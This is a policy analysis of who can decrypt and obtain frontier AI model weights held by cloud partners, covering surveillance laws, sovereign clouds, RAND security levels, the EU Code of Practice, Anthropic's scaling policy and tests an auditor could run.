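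The limit to encryption applied by the operator could matter for weights. If a storage service encrypts a developer's files on arrival, the operator has applied the encryption, even if the wrapping key is in the developer's own system. The law seems to leave less room for a demand if the developer encrypts the files before uploading them, because the operator has then not applied the encryption. This is a reading of the text, and no public ruling confirms it.

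British Apple users lost the protection because Apple stopped offering it. A developer that depends on a cloud provider's HYOK feature could lose it the same way, perhaps in only one country. The developer would be safer if it could encrypt its weights with software that the provider doesn't control.

### Powers beyond criminal investigations

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme's rules each year, but no judge approves the individual targets. A foreign developer could be a target if officials expected its account to contain foreign intelligence. An American developer could not be a target, although agencies may collect its messages to foreigners who are targets. Because the orders and most of the court's rulings are secret,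 outsiders would probably not find out if an agency had used the power to obtain weights. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must assist and extended the law to April 2026. Surveillance under rules the court has already approved can continue for a time after the law expires.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the US president to require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers of the most powerful models report who owned and possessed the weights and what measures protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026, during its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic said officials had threatened to use the Act to make it remove its restrictions on Claude. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act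 could force a developer to provide a model on terms the developer had rejected, and no court has decided whether the Act could force a developer to surrender its weights.

Governments can also order a company to withhold a model, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5. Such an order doesn't give the government a copy of the weights, so who holds the wrapping key matters much less.

Chinese law gives the authorities broader powers with fewer independent checks. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. The Counterterrorism Law requires telecommunications and internet companies to help the security services with decryption. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when those services need data for national security or criminal investigations, and it forbids companies in China to give data stored there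 to foreign courts or police without official approval. A provider operating in both countries could therefore receive an American order that Chinese law forbids it to obey.

Anyone who keeps a closed model's weights in China, together with a key that a local company can use, should assume that the state can get the weights. Several of the strongest Chinese developers publish their weights, so any government can obtain those without an order.

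### European sovereign clouds

Many European organisations want a cloud that is not subject to American government orders. Avoiding American providers altogether is difficult because AWS, Microsoft and Google have 70% of the European market, according to Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry at the Assemblée nationale. Companies now sell several kinds of "sovereign" cloud, which differ a good deal in who owns and runs them.

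| Cloud | Owner | Operator | The American company's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary European region of AWS, Azure or Google Cloud | The American company | The American company | Owns and runs everything |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through German companies | Amazon's subsidiaries, with staff in the EU | Owns it and supplies the software |
| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini | Bleu | Microsoft supplies the technology |
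| S3NS | Controlled by Thales | S3NS | Google supplies the technology and has a board observer without a vote |
| Disconnected installation on the customer's premises | Usually the customer | Usually the customer | Supplies the software |

Amazon's version does the least to change the legal position. Staff in Germany may be able to refuse improper instructions from Seattle, but a US court can order the parent company to produce whatever it controls. The Justice Department says corporate structure does not change this test. Amazon would have to show that it has no way to get the data from its subsidiary.

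Bleu and S3NS have a better argument. Microsoft told the French inquiry that it has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. Google described Thales as the sole master of S3NS. If these descriptions are accurate, Microsoft and Google don't have the files of Bleu's and S3NS's customers, so they couldn't produce them if a US court ordered them to.

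S3NS has also held SecNumCloud certification since December 2025 for its infrastructure, platform and container services. SecNumCloud is the French state's standard for clouds that hold sensitive data. It limits foreign ownership, and Google's representative acknowledged that the company cannot qualify because it and its capital are American.

European ownership does not fully protect a cloud from American orders. Orange, Capgemini and Thales all do business in the United States, so an American court might have jurisdiction over one of them and ask whether it controls its subsidiary's data. Bleu and S3NS also run American software. The US government could try to get Microsoft or Google to supply an altered update, or forbid them to supply updates at all. Bleu and S3NS can inspect an update before installing it, but a well-hidden change would be difficult to find in software of that size.

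European governments also have powers over these clouds. De Bilbao reminded the inquiry of the EU's e-evidence regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and has applied since August 2026. It lets an authority in one member state order a provider to produce or preserve data wherever it is stored. Using a French cloud means that one fewer government can easily reach a French developer's weights, but an American developer that put a copy there would give an additional government easy access.

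If the operator of a sovereign cloud stores the wrapping keys, a government with power over that operator can demand the readable files, just as it could from AWS. A developer that encrypts its weights before upload and keeps the key itself gets much of the same protection for stored files in any cloud, without paying for a sovereign one.

The difference matters once the model runs. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, dealt with a similar problem in its 2021 recommendations on sending personal data abroad. It accepted strong encryption as an effective safeguard for data that a foreign provider only stores, as long as the customer encrypts the data first and the keys stay in Europe or another place with adequate protection. But the Board could not think of an effective technical measure for cases where the provider needs readable data to do its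 work and the authorities in its country have excessive powers of access.

The recommendations apply to personal data, which most weights probably are not, but the technical reasoning also applies to weights. An encrypted backup of a model with an American provider fits the first situation. A model running on an American provider's ordinary servers fits the second, wherever the wrapping key is kept. Attested key release might avoid this problem, but only if the provider cannot defeat the hardware, even under a court order. Researchers extracted attestation keys cheaply in 2025, so a European developer whose main worry is American orders would do better to run its model on machines that a European company owns and operates.

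## What do security standards and safety rules ask about custody?

A rule that developers must encrypt their stored weights does not specify who can decrypt them. Developers can comply by using a key managed by the cloud provider or one kept in their own vault. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes stricter rules for the key, as part of five security levels that range from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable governments. RAND describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so nobody certifies that a developer has reached one.

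### RAND's five levels

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts from government, the security industry and AI companies which attackers could carry out each one. It then assigned defences to levels, each of which includes the defences in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it adds about the key |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Encryption of at least 128 bits, with no rule about where the key is |
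| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | 256-bit encryption, with every key in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the developer's own staff | Keys on devices that the developer does not share with other organisations |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | A key generated inside a TEE and stored only there |
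| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | No alternative way to retrieve the key |

At SL2, RAND wants encryption to add protection "beyond just programmatic access control." A provider-managed key doesn't add that protection. A customer-managed key comes closer, but the second permission it requires is also just an entry in an access policy.

The SL3 rule about shared devices would probably exclude a large cloud provider's ordinary KMS, which typically serves many customers from the same HSMs. A developer could comply by using its own HSM.

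SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight. A developer that keeps its weights and their key in one cloud account arguably has only one layer. An external key manager adds a second layer against intruders, but not against the cloud provider, which still receives the data keys.

### A key that never leaves the machine

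At SL4, RAND wants the TEE to run only prespecified, audited and signed code. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs the response, but it must not be able to output the weights or the key.

Read literally, this requires the KMS to run inside the TEE, whereas NVIDIA's design puts it outside. Since nobody can then fetch the key, much of the control over it passes to the people who approve and sign the software. RAND's other measures limit that control. From SL3 up, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours to give colleagues time to notice a malicious change.

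RAND's SL4 rule asks for a TEE only "when available." It also asks that the TEE resist physical attacks, and RAND noted in 2024 that the TEEs built into AI chips did not. The TEE.fail attack shows that TEEs in main processors are vulnerable too. A developer could therefore claim to meet SL4 without any TEE, on the grounds that no suitable one exists, so the claim is unclear unless the developer says whether it uses one.

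RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, the general name for this use of TEEs, was a strategic next step. They agreed much less about the top levels as a whole. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

SL5 adds what RAND calls an "irrecoverable key policy", which bars alternative access and systems for retrieving keys. This seems to rule out the escrow copies and divided backup keys that protect a developer against losing its key. A developer at SL5 would have to accept that risk, or keep another copy of the weights under a different key and protect that copy equally well. RAND accepts this drawback because it puts security well ahead of availability at this level.

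### How much may leave the building?

Even if the key never leaves the TEE, the approved software can still leak weights in its answers. SL4 therefore also limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are, using hardware such as low-capacity cables. RAND suggests a yearly limit of perhaps 5% of the weights' size, but says setting the figure accurately needs more research.

For a 2 TB model, 5% is 100 GB a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows 800 tokens a second, enough to serve 16 people at 50 tokens a second each. If the limit applied to a whole data centre, the developer could hardly run a commercial service there.

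RAND lets the protected area be as small as one device, which would make the limit much easier to meet. With 1,000 separately protected servers, the service could send 800,000 tokens a second. But a thief who controlled the output of all the servers could take a different slice of the weights from each and assemble the whole model in about a week.

A developer with several partners has a similar problem. If ten partners each run the model at a site that may send out up to 5% of it a year, half the model could leave in a year without any site exceeding its limit. To prevent this, the developer would have to set one total for all copies and divide it among the partners. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate work, and others thought they were ineffective and harmful to that work.

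### Do the levels leave room for a partner?

RAND considered five environments, including one in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. Yet RAND's SL3 rules allow no third-party service to access the weights. At SL4, third parties may never access the weights or the protected area around them.

These rules are compatible only if a partner can run a model without access to its weights, which attested key release is meant to allow. A partner that can decrypt the weights whenever it likes would fail SL3. Services such as Amazon Bedrock are harder to classify, because AWS keeps its operators out of the machines but controls the software that runs on them.

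Another SL3 rule requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights, and the copies must stay within the developer's access control system. Bedrock's copies are in AWS accounts that the developer cannot enter. Even if AWS guards them well, these copies seem to break the rule unless a private contract gives the developer some control over them.

RAND expects developers at SL3 to use suppliers, but any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach the weights must have security comparable to the developer's own. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide enough isolation for SL4, though a more specialised service might. The developer's hardware would need at least a room of its own, and the provider's technicians would presumably be barred from the protected area as third parties.

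RAND points out that weights are still open to theft if a less secure copy exists, however good the rest of the system is. If a developer protects its own copy at SL4 and a partner protects another at SL2, a thief only needs to defeat the SL2 protections.

### The 2026 draft for the highest level

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not then achievable. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach it in the United States, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has started to write detailed requirements with contributions from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

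The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues therefore put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave must be in a single building, and the developer has to carry large transfers between enclaves by hand on encrypted media, much as OpenAI reportedly carried o3's weights to Los Alamos in briefcases.

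A model on this network could not answer requests from the public internet, so a service like Bedrock could not run on it. The draft is written mainly for developers whose models do AI research internally. A partner could still supply a data centre if the building met every requirement. The partner's staff would need the draft's strictest vetting to enter the protected zones without an escort, and would have to work in pairs.

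Each AI chip would store its keys in a separate secure component that the host computer cannot reach. The chip, not the host, would control access to the chip's memory. The chip would also encrypt data on its links to other chips, verify a signature on all code before running it, and resist being physically opened. These measures would remove much of the advantage a partner gets from owning the rest of the machine.

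It would also make the chip maker more important to custody. Under the draft, a chip accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify the firmware can switch off the other protections. Someone with the manufacturer's signing key might therefore be able to get the weights without the developer's keys.

Chips on the market do not meet these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor, and that commercial designs are not designed to protect against physical attacks. They advise developers to negotiate with chip makers early, because new hardware security features take years to develop.

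They also warn that an attacker who controls the host might extract the weights by running signed, approved operations in an order that nobody intended. As possible defences, they suggest having the chip enforce an approved sequence, or merging operations into larger units and checking each unit as a whole. It is still unclear whether either would work for training and other complex tasks.

A partner may receive more than a model's weights. Bedrock's deployment accounts, for example, also include copies of developers' training software, which is valuable and which a standard covering only the weights would miss. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from RAND, applies RAND's five-level approach to the methods and know-how behind AI models. These are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, so no single key can protect them all.

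### The EU Code of Practice

EU law requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help them comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Companies can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

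According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the Code's general security requirement is "an adequate level of cybersecurity". It applies to a company's physical infrastructure and to its models throughout their lifecycle, and is meant to prevent unauthorised release, access and theft. The chapter also covers insider risks.

This general requirement can be read to cover a partner's copy of the weights, because a model that customers use through Bedrock is still in its lifecycle. The reference to a company's own infrastructure might instead suggest that a partner's data centre is somebody else's responsibility. The first reading better fits the purpose of preventing theft, since a thief who steals the model from Bedrock gets the same weights.

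The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk. "Provider" here normally means the developer, not the company that owns the computers. A regulator investigating a theft from a serving partner would therefore probably start with the developer, even if the developer had no access to the partner's systems. The developer would need a contract that let it get the facts about the theft from the partner.

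Companies that sign the Code also accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This could gradually raise the standard for custody. As cloud providers sell more tools for attested key release, a developer will find it harder to justify a provider-managed key for a dangerous model. Researchers have broken the hardware behind attestation, but that is a better reason to add physical security than to leave the key with the provider.

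The Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for information, access to models and recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission could use a request for information to find out who controls the keys at each partner, which the companies do not publish. A recall would test the custody arrangement, because the developer may need each partner's help to stop the servers and delete the weights.

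### What has Anthropic promised about partners?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's public commitment on managing the risks of its models. Version 2.0, from October 2024, contained a security standard for models that reached AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The standard required Anthropic to document how all relevant models would meet the criteria, even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

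This was a sensible rule, since it did not let Anthropic exclude a copy of the weights just because another company ran it. However, it did not specify what kind of documentation was good enough. For a model on Bedrock, Anthropic would have depended on evidence from AWS.

Anthropic also published a non-binding outline of its ASL-3 security plans in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Employees would get temporary access to weights, and only after a hardware authentication prompt, a written reason and a colleague's approval. None of the outline's 17 measures mentions encryption keys or partners' copies. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard to a released model with Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

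That same month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the ASL-3 standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. Previously, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. ASL-3 therefore differs from RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders. Anthropic's summary of the change does not specify whether a partner's engineer counts as an insider. If so, ASL-3 does not cover theft of the weights by a skilled engineer at a cloud provider.

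Anthropic described its 2025 revisions as minor and listed no change to the rule about partners, so the rule presumably applied until February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a comprehensive rewrite built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models. Its chapters no longer include an ASL-3 security standard, and an appendix contains "Notes on ASLs". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, keeps the same structure.

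No chapter title in the new versions mentions partners, but that doesn't prove Anthropic dropped the commitment, because the earlier rule was one item within a longer standard. The scope of the Risk Reports is more encouraging, since a report on all deployed models should cover Claude on Bedrock and Google Cloud as well as the copies Anthropic runs itself.

Since April 2026, the policy has also allowed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewer could ask Anthropic to show, partner by partner, who can decrypt the weights. The policy allows redactions, so the public might not see the answer, but a reviewer who had seen it could say whether the published conclusions were fair.

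### Evidence that would satisfy an auditor

If a developer tells an auditor that its weights are "encrypted at rest" at every partner, the auditor still cannot tell which arrangement protects them. But each arrangement behaves differently when someone tries to read a file. The tests below are based on those differences, not on a published audit standard.

| Arrangement | Evidence that would identify it | What would remain unproven |
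|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | A test user with permission to read the storage, but no separate key permission, receives readable weights | Which of the provider's staff can use the key |
| Customer-managed key | The same user gets a refusal, and the key's record shows that the developer owns the key and sets its policy | That the provider cannot bypass the policy |
| BYOK | The key's record shows an import, and the developer can produce the original | That the provider erases its copy when told to |
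| HYOK | Reads fail when the developer disconnects its key manager, and the developer's own log shows earlier requests | That the provider has kept no data key or readable weights |
| Encryption before upload | The storage service returns encrypted files even to a user with both storage and key permissions | That the weights are safe on the server that decrypts them |
| Attested key release | An approved server gets the key, and one with a single altered program does not | That nobody has extracted the hardware's signing key |
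| Key generated inside a TEE | The audited code has no function for exporting the key, and every running server proves that it uses that code | That the hardware resists physical attack |

The auditor should choose the file and the server, and give little notice, because a partner could otherwise prepare one machine that passes. The tests for customer-managed keys and HYOK need a newly started server and a file that nobody has read recently, because a cached data key could make a read succeed when it should fail.

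Ownership of the key's account is especially important when a partner serves the model. If the partner is the cloud provider's customer, a customer-managed key can belong to the partner. If the software company in the hospital example, rather than the developer, had created the key, the cloud provider's records would show the same type of key, but the developer couldn't change the policy or see the log.

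An auditor needs the names of everyone who can use the key, edit its policy, reset the administrators' passwords or, with a TEE, sign the approved software. The auditor can test the policy by having an ordinary administrator try to grant himself access. If he succeeds without a second person's approval, the policy offers little protection against him.

These results apply only to the copies the auditor tested. A developer with weights in ten Bedrock regions would need a complete inventory of the stored copies, including backups and quantised or fine-tuned versions, listing the key used for each. The auditor could compare the inventory with the partner's storage bills and deployment records to look for missing copies.

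Logs are more convincing if the company being audited cannot edit them. At SL4, RAND suggests protecting monitoring logs with hardware that lets data flow only one way, into a separate network. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous checks of attestation and for logs that reveal tampering. With such records, an auditor could check what software each server had run over the previous six months, not just on the day of the visit.

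Developers can also leave a decoy. RAND describes placing a fake copy of the weights where nobody has a reason to open it, and Anthropic's 2024 plans also included fake weights. In a partner's storage, a fake model with its own key would expose anyone who tried to decrypt it through the KMS. Many experts consider decoys ineffective, according to RAND, and a careful insider might recognise one. Still, a decoy costs little, and the partner only has to keep its existence secret.

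The value of these requirements depends partly on the auditor's independence. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues would let a developer's chief security officer or a site security manager approve its facilities, but they ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. RAND's model for outside testing is more demanding. From SL3 upward, an elite external team gets the system's design and code, an employee's login details and enough money for a complicated attack. To test a model hosted by a partner, the team would need the same access to the partner's systems, including the login of someone who maintains the servers.
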